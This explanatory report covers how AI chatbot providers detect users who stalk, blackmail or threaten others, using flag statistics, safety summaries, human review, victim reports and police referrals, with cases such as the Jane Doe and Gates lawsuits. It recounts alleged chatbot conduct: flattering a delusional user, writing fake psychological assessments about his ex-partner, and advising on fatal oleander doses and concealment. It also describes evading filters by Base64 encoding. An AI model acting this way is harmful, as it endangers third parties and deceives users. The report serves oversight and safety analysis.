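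### Adding up evidence

One conversation will rarely take a provider from 1 in 100,000 to a probability high enough for a ban. Several conversations might. The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the number of offenders with the number of innocent users:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often offenders show a signal than innocent users do. The first detector in the example flags 90% of offenders and 1% of innocent users, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90.

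A user might ask for a woman's new address, mention that she has blocked him, ask when her gym class ends, request a message written in her friend's name, and ask how to avoid being recognised outside her home. If each of these signals is ten times more common among offenders than among other users, and the signals are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely within either group, then the five together multiply the odds that he is an offender by 100,000. Starting odds of 1 to 100,000 would become roughly even.

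The signals are unlikely to be independent. Someone writing a thriller about a stalker could easily ask all five questions, and once he has asked the first, he is much more likely to ask the others. The last column of the table shows the result if each signal after the first only doubles the odds.

| Signals so far | Probability if every signal multiplies the odds by ten | Probability if each later signal only doubles them |
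|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.16% |

A provider that wrongly assumed independence would think it had enough evidence for a ban when it did not have enough even for the human review in the earlier table.

More signals of the same kind may not solve the problem. Suppose 100,000 of the billion users are writing such thrillers, and they and all 10,000 offenders eventually show every signal on the provider's list. Even if the list flags no one else, its precision can't exceed about 9%. To do better, the provider needs a signal that separates novelists from stalkers, such as whether the woman and her gym are real.

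Akpinar and colleagues found strong clustering in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 real conversations collected for research on delusions. After the system flagged a reply for one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than average to receive the same flag, depending on the behaviour. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply much more often than they would by chance.

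This clustering has two possible explanations. Some conversations may contain much more of the behaviour than others, which would make repeated flags useful evidence, or something harmless in a conversation may keep triggering the detector. In another dataset, of conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, a language model flagged 27% of replies for claiming to have a physical body. About three-quarters of these contained actions between asterisks, a common way to write role-play. Akpinar and colleagues could not tell whether the model was mistaking fiction for sincere claims. If it was, an evening of role-play would produce many false flags, all from the same mistake.

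A provider can reduce this problem by treating closely related signals as one, or by measuring how often real offenders and innocent users show each combination. It also has to count evidence of innocence, because if a system only adds suspicion, the people who use the chatbot most will eventually look dangerous. For example, a later request to turn the messages into a film script should lower the odds that the user is an offender.

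Old evidence can also lose value. Suppose a signal appears in 10% of months for an offender and 1% of months for an innocent user, independently each month. Seeing it in a given month multiplies the odds that the user is an offender by ten. Over two years, 92% of offenders and 21% of innocent users will have shown it at least once, so a permanent mark on the account multiplies those odds by only about four. Dating each signal and letting old ones expire makes the evidence more accurate and better protects users' privacy.

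### What the provider would have to remember

To add up evidence from several conversations, a provider has to keep something from each one and link it to the same user. It can choose how much to keep.

| What it keeps | What it can connect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A dated risk score | Repeated alarms on one account | The scores don't show whether the alarms have the same cause |
| A short note | Related requests from one user | A mistake in the note affects later decisions |
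| A note that identifies the target | One user's repeated interest in the same person | The target has a record with a company she may never have used |
| The full conversation | Patterns that nobody had thought to look for | A leak or legal demand can expose everything |

OpenAI already uses short notes of this kind. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT can then use that context if a later request looks harmless on its own. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, which it does not specify, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

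In tests that spread signs of risk across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases and did not publish the starting rates, so it is unclear how many dangerous requests still got through. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT suspicious of an innocent user in several later conversations.

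OpenAI describes the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, and says nothing about using them to decide which users to ban or refer to the police. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity, but it does not mention fraud or sextortion.

Tracking a named target is harder than tracking an account, because a stalker may give a woman's full name once and afterwards write "my ex" or "she", or upload a photograph. Software has to link all of these to the same person. If it links references too readily, it may confuse two women with the same name and wrongly flag a user as obsessed with one of them, but if it links too few, it may miss a real obsession.

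Replacing the woman's name with a hash would give her little protection. Anyone who can run the same hashing software on a list of names can check which ones appear in the records. A secret key would make this harder, but staff with access to the key could still search for her.

Linking mentions of the same target from different accounts could expose an offender who uses two accounts. It could also connect the offender's conversations with those of the victim, who may have asked the same chatbot for help. The provider would then have an index of who has discussed whom, which would be useful to a stalker who worked for the company or bribed an employee.

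*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) suggests a way to limit the linking. Its system looks for groups of accounts that manipulate a service together. It first scores the overall activity in a period without information about which accounts took part. It looks up the accounts and adds the evidence to their records only after that score is fixed.

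An AI provider could adapt this by scoring each conversation without the user's history, then looking up earlier scores only if the new one is high. One mistaken flag would be less likely to influence every later score, and the provider would not need to link most people's conversations. But the method would miss a stalker whose requests all look ordinary on their own, which is the case that linking is supposed to catch.

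### The privacy objection

The main objection to this kind of detection is that a provider would have to monitor a billion people to find perhaps 10,000 offenders. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and fears that they may not have told anyone else. If they think the provider is keeping a record of suspicious remarks, some will stop asking for help. A woman with a violent partner may be among the first to stop, because her questions resemble an offender's and she has good reason to worry about who might read them.

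Stored records can also serve purposes that the provider never intended. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 requests for other information and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. If a provider kept a database of risk scores or named targets, governments could request that too. A regime could use records meant to help a safety team find users who ask about a former girlfriend to find users who ask about a politician.

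One reply is that automated scanning does not invade privacy the way a human reader does. This is persuasive for the 99% of users the first detector never flags, provided the system keeps nothing about them. It is much less so for the ten million it flags by mistake, because a flag is meant to get a person to look.

Another reply is that the targets have privacy too. A woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to find her new address loses far more privacy than he does when software checks his request. This is a strong argument for checking requests as they arrive and refusing the harmful ones, which requires no long-term record. It is a weaker argument for keeping notes on everyone who mentions a former partner, since most of them are not looking for anybody.

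Akpinar and colleagues propose four safeguards for their own system:

- Analyse the chatbot's replies, so that users' messages play as small a part as possible.
- Test the detector on synthetic or outside data instead of routinely reading real users' conversations.
- Encrypt the results, restrict access to them and delete them when they are no longer needed.
- Do not treat a flag as evidence of harm to a user, or use it to judge a particular user or conversation.

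The third safeguard would suit almost any system. The first works well when the chatbot's behaviour is the problem, such as when it gives out a private address. It works less well for Daniel, because a reply that contains a friendly message from a student doesn't show who asked for it or why. One of the eight behaviours, encouraging users to violate someone's privacy, is close to helping a stalker, but the detectors flagged it so rarely that Akpinar and colleagues left it out of their clustering analysis.

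The fourth safeguard rules out using the system to find individual offenders, but a provider could still use it to count how often each version of its chatbot encourages users to track people, then correct a version that does so more often than the others. This would protect potential targets without creating a file on any user, though it would not stop a man who already has his target's address.

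The second safeguard protects innocent users from having people read their conversations, but it makes it harder to know how well a detector works. Among the flags that people checked, the two-stage system's precision fell from about 97% on public examples from the research on delusions to 76% on the Replika conversations, and the simple classifier's fell from 66% to 38%. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detector's estimated probabilities may not hold for real users either. A provider that never examined real flags could therefore ban users at an estimated probability of 25% without knowing that the true probability was 2%.

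## Human review, appeals and reports from victims

A detector's estimates can be badly wrong for real users, so providers need people to check its flags before taking serious action. On April 28, 2026, OpenAI explained how its staff do this. A woman had sued the company on April 9, alleging that one of its reviewers had restored her stalker's ChatGPT account.

### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's procedure has five main steps:

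1. Detection: classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation.
2. Review: a trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time.
3. Decision: the reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation or sends the case for closer review.
4. Enforcement: if the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones.
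5. Appeal: the user can contest the decision, and OpenAI reviews the appeal.

A closer review can end in a police referral.

OpenAI gives no time limit for any of these steps, and it doesn't explain whether an appeal goes to someone other than the original reviewer. It also doesn't describe a way for non-users to report someone. If a reviewer wrongly clears a stalker, the woman he is stalking can't contest the decision, because she doesn't know about it.

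Anthropic granted roughly one in ten of the appeals it received in the first half of 2026. Reversing a ban is not in itself a sign of carelessness, because a provider that never did so would leave many innocent people locked out.

Human review also reduces the privacy of people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires confidentiality. But two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

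### What Jane Doe alleges

A San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. In the *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers at Edelson PC filed on April 9, she alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT heavily for months and came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea.

According to Doe, ChatGPT's responses favored his side of their breakup, and it wrote dozens of reports about her that looked like psychological assessments. One allegedly gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several had an invented citation style that suggested a link to the American Psychological Association. She alleges he sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

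Doe has much better evidence for some allegations than for others. She has no direct access to the user's chat logs, but she learned about his dealings with OpenAI because he blind-copied her on his emails to the company.

| Date | What Doe alleges | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About August 28, 2025 | OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and denied his appeal the same day | Emails he copied to her |
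| August 29 | OpenAI restored the account and apologised to him | Emails he copied to her |
| By August 31 | He sent OpenAI a link to a report with her full name in the title; the reply dealt with his login problem | Emails he copied to her |
| About September 25 | One of his chats was called "Violence list expansion" | A screenshot he sent her |
| November 13 | She told OpenAI that he was stalking her, gave his name and email address, and asked for a permanent ban | Her own email |
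| November 14 | OpenAI's support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling", then never wrote again | The reply |
| December 30 to January 6, 2026 | He threatened her | Voicemails, a text and an encoded message |

In one voicemail, he allegedly warned Doe that she did not have long to walk away with her legs intact. She also alleges that he had ChatGPT convert a sentence about her disappearance into Base64, a code that makes text look like random letters and numbers, and then told her family to have an AI system decode it. A messaging platform that searched for threatening words would probably have missed the encoded text, but ChatGPT would have received the original sentence.

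Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

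### What her evidence can and cannot establish

The emails, if authentic, show that OpenAI banned the man, denied his appeal and reversed its decision a day later. They don't show who reversed it or what that person had read.

Doe alleges that a human reviewer cleared a user's account that contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Those chats may not have existed when the reviewer looked. Doe knows their titles from a screenshot that the user sent almost four weeks after OpenAI restored his account, and elsewhere in the complaint her lawyers use the same titles as evidence that he became more dangerous after he regained access.

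One of the titles is also probably less sinister than it sounds. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests, as a guess, that "fetal suffocation" refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea suffocates her fetus. The list of files he sent to OpenAI supports this reading. It includes one called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea" and another about a claim that 400 million such asphyxiations happen each night. Text like that might have triggered the mass-casualty flag, although there is no direct evidence of what did.

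It is also unclear what OpenAI did after Doe's report. Her lawyers allege in the complaint that it "did nothing". In their request for an emergency order, they make the narrower claim that it took no action she could see. Someone may have reviewed the account and decided not to act. Her lawyers say the account was still active and unrestricted when they contacted the company in April.

### OpenAI's response and the court order

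OpenAI said publicly in April that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It also said that it first learned of the problem on April 8 and cut off the account that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That conflicts with Doe's allegation that she reported the man in November and received a reply the next day. Both claims could be partly true if her email never got past customer support.

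Doe's lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order, which is an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. They wanted the court to make OpenAI:

- block the man's access to ChatGPT
- make sure he had not opened new accounts
- tell Doe if he tried to return
- notify the police and other potential victims if the company had reason to think he was a threat
- preserve his chat logs and give them to her

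On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17.

OpenAI objected that a court order barring a man from using ChatGPT for any purpose could violate his right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy describes this as a serious concern, partly because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear from him. OpenAI could have banned him voluntarily without raising the same constitutional problem. A provider's own review can therefore protect a victim faster than a court can.

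The order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026), Robert Tauler, an outside lawyer, called the causal link between OpenAI's product and the harm "very attenuated". Nathan Mubasher, another outside lawyer, thought the reinstatement would be much harder to defend than the chatbot's behaviour, because a person had made that decision with full information. The claim that the reviewer had full information is still only an allegation, and OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence of what the reviewer knew.

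Doe's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), still listed the case on May 27, three weeks after the scheduled hearing, but mentioned no ruling. California has grouped several other lawsuits over GPT-4o, the model the man allegedly used, into one proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Decisions there could influence Doe's case even if it stays separate.

### A flag for mass harm and a threat to one woman

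If Doe's account is accurate, the flag was for mass-casualty weapons, but the misuse she describes was aimed mainly at her. A reviewer who found no weapons could correctly conclude that the flag was a mistake and still restore a stalker's access to ChatGPT.

When someone appeals a ban for dangerous activity, a provider could check the account for other severe harms, including threats to a named person, before restoring it. A language model could limit how much staff read by summarising the account and selecting only the passages that might matter. The check would affect only a tiny fraction of all users.

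The man's chats alone might not have been enough to reveal the harassment, because someone who asks a chatbot to analyse a former partner may just be trying to understand a breakup. Doe could add that he had sent the results to her family and business associates, and that she considered him a stalker. A classifier that reads only ChatGPT conversations might not have had this information, because the harassment took place elsewhere.

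OpenAI allegedly had three warnings about the same man within three months: its own flag, his email linking to the report about Doe, and Doe's notice. A provider could attach such warnings to the user's account. Whoever opened Doe's notice would then have seen that OpenAI had recently banned the man and that he had already sent it a report about her.

Reports from targets can also be much more precise than automated flags. Suppose targets report only 1% of the 10,000 offenders in the earlier invented example, giving 100 genuine reports. Mistaken or malicious people send another 900. One report in ten would then be right, compared with about one in 1,100 of the first detector's flags. That easily justifies a human review, but not a ban without that review. The reports would still miss 9,900 offenders, so the provider would also need its detectors.

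### What a reporting channel needs

A victim may not be a customer, so she needs a way to report without an account. The form should ask for things she is likely to have, such as the messages or documents, the dates they arrived, the sender's contact details, and any police report or protection order. It should also ask whether she is in immediate danger, so staff can read the most urgent reports first. For intimate images, she could submit a hash instead of the picture, as young people can with NCMEC's Take It Down service.

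The provider then has to find the right account. Doe had the man's name and email address, which should have made this easy. In the invented case of Daniel and Maria, Maria has only a text message from an unfamiliar number. With her permission, a provider could search its chatbot's recent replies for a distinctive sentence from the text. The search would have to be narrow because it would include other people's private conversations.

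A match would not prove that the account's owner was the offender. Maria might have pasted the same message into the chatbot to ask whether it was a scam, and the search could find her own account. A reviewer would need to check whether the chatbot wrote the words or the user pasted them in. The provider should also preserve the relevant records as soon as it finds a match, in case the user deletes them.

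An abuser could use the same channel against his victim. Jason Leidel, the Navy officer who tried to get his ex-wife fired and evicted, could have sent his false allegations to her AI provider as well. An abuser might hope that the provider would ban her or reveal what she had asked about leaving him. Some precautions would make this harder:

- A report leads to a review and never automatically to a ban.
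- The number of reports is not treated as evidence, because one person can send twenty.
- The provider does not reveal anything from the account to the person who made the report.
- Staff compare any screenshot of a conversation with the provider's own records. An employer or court can't easily do this, so the provider is unusually well placed to detect a fake.

The provider should also avoid telling a reported user who made the report. Doe's lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that she was using a pseudonym because her stalker had made death threats and believed in a broad conspiracy against him. But a falsely accused user can't easily defend himself against an anonymous report. The provider can reduce this problem by basing any ban on the user's own conversations and telling him which rule he broke. If he broke no rule in those conversations, the provider has little reason to ban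 him, even if he is harassing someone by other means.

A deadline would stop reports from being forgotten. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit for removing images would be a reasonable starting point for a first decision on a stalking report, with faster review for threats of immediate violence. Under that limit, Doe would have had a decision by November 15. Instead, her lawyers say, the man kept access to ChatGPT for almost five more months, although he was in custody for part of that time.

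An earlier ban from ChatGPT might not have prevented the threats, since the user did not need AI to leave the voicemails or send the text. It would have stopped him from generating more reports about Doe, at least until he opened another account or moved to another chatbot.

The person who made the report needs an answer. If the provider confirms the misuse, it can tell her that it has acted and give her a case number that the police can use when they request records. If it finds nothing, it can send the same neutral reply every time, so that an abuser can't use the form to learn whether his victim has an account. She should also be able to send new evidence and ask for another review, just as a banned user can appeal.

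Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, makes an allegation similar to Doe's. According to Tech Observer, he says OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025.

A provider can answer a victim's report without sharing the user's conversations, which may contain his medical history or the names of other victims. Judge Kahn's order gave the logs to Doe's lawyers, who can look for threats without publishing everything. Courts can allow much wider access after a serious crime. In the lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

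A good channel for reports from victims may also create legal risk for the provider. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make if a target has already sent the provider a detailed warning. Some providers may be reluctant to invite such reports unless the law requires it.

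### How existing reporting routes compare

Existing laws require some of these features, but only for certain kinds of content.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Time limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email addresses, as Doe describes them | Anyone | Any misuse | None that Doe mentions | An acknowledgement, in her case |
| Request under the US Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone acting for them | Intimate images on covered platforms | 48 hours | Removal; the FTC also recommends a tracking number |
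| Notice under the EU's Digital Services Act | Anyone | Illegal content on a hosting service | No fixed limit, but the service must act in a timely way | An acknowledgement and a decision |

None of the legal routes applies to Doe's case. The reports about her were not intimate images, and she lives in California, not the EU. California's SB 1119 will require companion chatbot operators to accept reports from outsiders, but only about risks to children who use the chatbot.

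The EU route would also be awkward for a victim in Europe. A notice has to give the exact electronic location of the illegal content, such as a web address, but someone who receives a generated report by email may have only a PDF. How far the hosting rules apply to private conversations with a chatbot is also unsettled. The EU law addresses malicious reports by requiring online platforms to warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a time. A provider that copied this rule would have to distinguish these senders from frightened victims who write repeatedly because nobody answers.

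AI providers' written policies are a poor guide to which company handles reports best. As Doe's lawyers point out, OpenAI's rules already prohibited harassment, profiling and social scoring when she wrote to the company. Researchers could compare companies more fairly by testing their reporting channels directly. They could open accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, use each one to prepare harassment of a consenting volunteer, and have the volunteer send every company the same report. They could then record how long each company took, whether it found the account and what it told the volunteer. They should also send false reports about harmless accounts, because a company that banned every reported account would do very well on the first test.

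## Warning the police or the intended victim

A provider that bans an offender takes a chatbot away from him but doesn't warn his target that she is in danger. To warn her, the provider has to contact her or the police. US law mostly leaves that decision to the provider.

### The "imminent and credible" test

OpenAI's test for a police referral is whether there is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, which means staff must believe that the user may well do what he describes, and soon. OpenAI uses structured criteria to assess this risk, but its April 2026 policy does not list them.

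The test resembles an exception in American privacy law. The Stored Communications Act generally bars online providers from giving customers' data to the government. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a provider may share the data if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. The exception doesn't require a report, and it covers only disclosures to government bodies, so a provider could not rely on it to show a man's messages to the woman he has threatened.

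Darren Zhou's threats against his former girlfriend clearly met OpenAI's test. In March 2026, Zhou began telling ChatGPT about their breakup, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. He described her hobbies and the places she often went, and wrote that he would kill her before the end of the month. According to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), he also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none.

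In May, federal agents gave two months of Zhou's messages to the local sheriff's office, and officers went to check on the woman. She told them that he had been jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps, and she had saved screenshots. Until then, nobody had seen both her evidence of the stalking and the murder plan that OpenAI knew about.

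Police arrested Zhou that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction. These accounts do not include the date OpenAI contacted the FBI, so it is unclear how quickly the warning reached her.

### When the harm is already under way

Suppose Zhou had only asked ChatGPT where his former girlfriend might be on a Tuesday evening and how to reach her from a new number, and had never mentioned killing anyone. He would still have been stalking her, but a reviewer might have found no sign of imminent violence.

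The table applies OpenAI's published test to some invented cases. The last column is a guess, since OpenAI does not publish its individual decisions.

| What the reviewer finds | Is the threat credible? | Is physical harm imminent? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man plans to shoot his former girlfriend this month | Yes, if the details fit | Yes | Police referral |
| A man keeps finding new ways to contact a woman who has blocked him | Yes, he is already doing it | No sign of it | Ban |
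| A man threatens to send a fake nude of an adult to her employer | Yes | Not from him, though she may harm herself | Ban |
| A man controls his wife's money, phone and movements | Yes | Unclear | Ban or closer review |
| A man blackmails a 15-year-old with a fake nude | Yes | Not from him, though the child may self-harm | Report to NCMEC's CyberTipline |

The test works best for a single violent event that has not happened yet. Stalking, blackmail and coercion can continue for months, and may cause fear, isolation or financial loss. Blackmail can also put someone's life at risk without any threat of violence, as Elijah Heacock's death shows.

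The victim's age matters too, because the US duty to report child abuse material has no equivalent when an offender blackmails a 19-year-old.

Some stalking cases pass the test for referral. According to Rijo, when OpenAI announced its referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it linked to two news reports as examples of the referrals' value, and one was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

A provider could recognise more such cases by asking separately whether someone is already harming an identifiable person. Repeated contact after a refusal makes a later threat more credible, because the offender has already shown that he will act. A provider could also keep the records of a case that does not meet the threshold for referral, so that they still exist if the victim goes to the police.

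### Tumbler Ridge

A mass shooting, not a one-to-one harm, drew public attention to OpenAI's referral criteria. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Van Dort, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

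Police say that in February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life (figures from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI told the police about the banned account only after the attack. After her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, although it had a system for detecting banned users who return.

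Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that if OpenAI discovered the original account under its current criteria, it would refer the account to the police. She promised direct contact points with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence.

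OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had started working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". The shooting made the new criteria public and led to further promises.

### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

OpenAI's earlier rule sounded much like the current one. Gizmodo reported that human reviewers could contact the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The main change is that reviewers can now find an imminent and credible risk even if the user hasn't stated the target, means and timing of the violence. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases.

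O'Leary's wording reflects this. She used "planning" to explain the 2025 decision and "risk" to describe the new criteria, and someone can pose a risk without having written down a plan.

This flexibility probably helps more with potential mass shooters than with stalkers or blackmailers. Someone who writes about attacking a school may never name a victim or a date. In one-to-one harm, a reviewer often learns the target's name first but sees no sign of physical violence. A blackmailer could name his victim, his deadline and the friends who will receive the picture, and still not meet the test.

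O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is also hard to assess, because everyone knows what happened next. OpenAI could test its criteria by giving old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Those cases should include users who sounded violent but never hurt anyone, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by referring everyone.

An earlier referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police would have received a warning eight months before the attack, when OpenAI had seen no imminent plan, and they might have found no grounds to act.

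### Banned users who return

A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the user writes, unless he opens another account that it recognises. He may move to a different company's chatbot, whose staff don't know about the ban. A provider that bans someone for threatening violence should decide at the same time whether to refer him to the police, because it may not get more evidence.

A provider can look for returning users by linking accounts, as it does when investigating campaigns. But a violent man may share a device or internet connection with the partner he is abusing. Automatically banning every account linked to his could ban her too, perhaps while she is asking how to leave. Staff should check who is using a linked account before they close it.

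On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a way to intervene before banning a user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

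OpenAI already contacts private individuals in some cases, but they are people connected to the user. A parent may be able to stop a teenager who is threatening a classmate, but the classmate gets no alert. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also did not define the warning signs, so it is unclear when ChatGPT will intervene under the new measures.

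### The Gates lawsuit

It can be hard to know whom to warn, since a user may describe herself as the person in danger. On November 5, 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. He had fallen violently ill, and in September 2025 he found a handwritten note that listed substances and doses, some marked "lethal". The note also included a reminder to log out of ChatGPT and clear the conversations, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

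Gates alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's mistrust of him. According to the complaint, she asked about oleander, a poisonous plant, and said her husband might secretly feed it to her. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether oleander would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

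Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, so Gates's account remains an allegation. OpenAI responded that it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement as part of their investigation. Its response does not show whether it had flagged the conversations before Gates went to the police.

If Gates is right, a reviewer who believed his wife's account would have thought she was the potential victim. Warning her would have revealed that OpenAI was watching, and a police referral might have named him as the suspect. If she was telling the truth, however, refusing to discuss poison symptoms could have put her in danger.

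In either case, ChatGPT could have explained how to get medical help and preserve suspicious food, without discussing fatal doses or how to conceal the plant. OpenAI would not have needed to work out which spouse to believe.

### Required reports and voluntary ones

The legal duty to report depends on the type of harm and the country.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does the provider have to report? | Who receives the information |
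|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Knowledge of apparent abuse material | Yes | NCMEC, which forwards it to police |
| US Stored Communications Act | Belief that there is an emergency involving death or serious physical injury | No | A government body |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Yes, if it is a hosting service | Police or judicial authorities |
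| Canada's Bill C-34, as introduced | Operation of a covered chatbot service | No, but it must be transparent about its reporting thresholds | The public |

The European duty could be much broader than OpenAI's test. Article 18 covers past and ongoing crimes as well as likely ones. If the EU's hosting rules cover private chats, a stalker who endangers someone's safety could trigger the duty even without an imminent plan to kill.

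In the United States, the largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if they fail to file child-safety reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the 126,597 child-safety reports the company made in the first half of 2026, but gives no count of violence referrals. In its October post, OpenAI announced more than 200 violence referrals for the third quarter.

If the child-safety reports continued at the same rate, OpenAI made roughly 300 of them for each violence referral. Image matching makes known child abuse material easier to detect, and the law requires the reports, so the ratio does not show how common this material is relative to credible threats.

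OpenAI also publishes how many emergency data requests it receives from governments, but in those cases the police contact OpenAI first. Between July and December 2025, it received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans or referral counts by country. The most useful figures for one-to-one harm would be how many referrals involved an identifiable target, how quickly OpenAI made them, and what the police found. A rise in total referrals could mean that OpenAI was finding more dangerous people, but it could also mean that it was reporting more innocent ones.

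OpenAI appears to be the only large AI provider that has announced a total for its violence referrals. Google's and Meta's general policies allow them to disclose user data to prevent death or serious physical harm. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes an exception to its usual limits on disclosure for emergencies that could cause "imminent physical harm or death". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for its referrals.

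Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to records described in The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports were about threats in Claude conversations. The company gave police information identifying the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The people at risk in these cases worked for the company that had the evidence, which is usually not true of a stalker's target.

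### The case for a duty to warn

Supporters of a legal duty to warn can cite a rule for therapists. In 1969, the student Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

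In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may involve warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient makes a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Most US states now require or allow therapists to give such warnings.

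The argument for applying a similar duty to AI providers is that they may have information that could save someone's life, while the person at risk has no way to get it. A woman who knows about a threat can stay with a friend, tell her workplace or ask for a protection order. Telling only the police may not be enough. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist told the police about the threat, but Tarasoff still didn't know about it.

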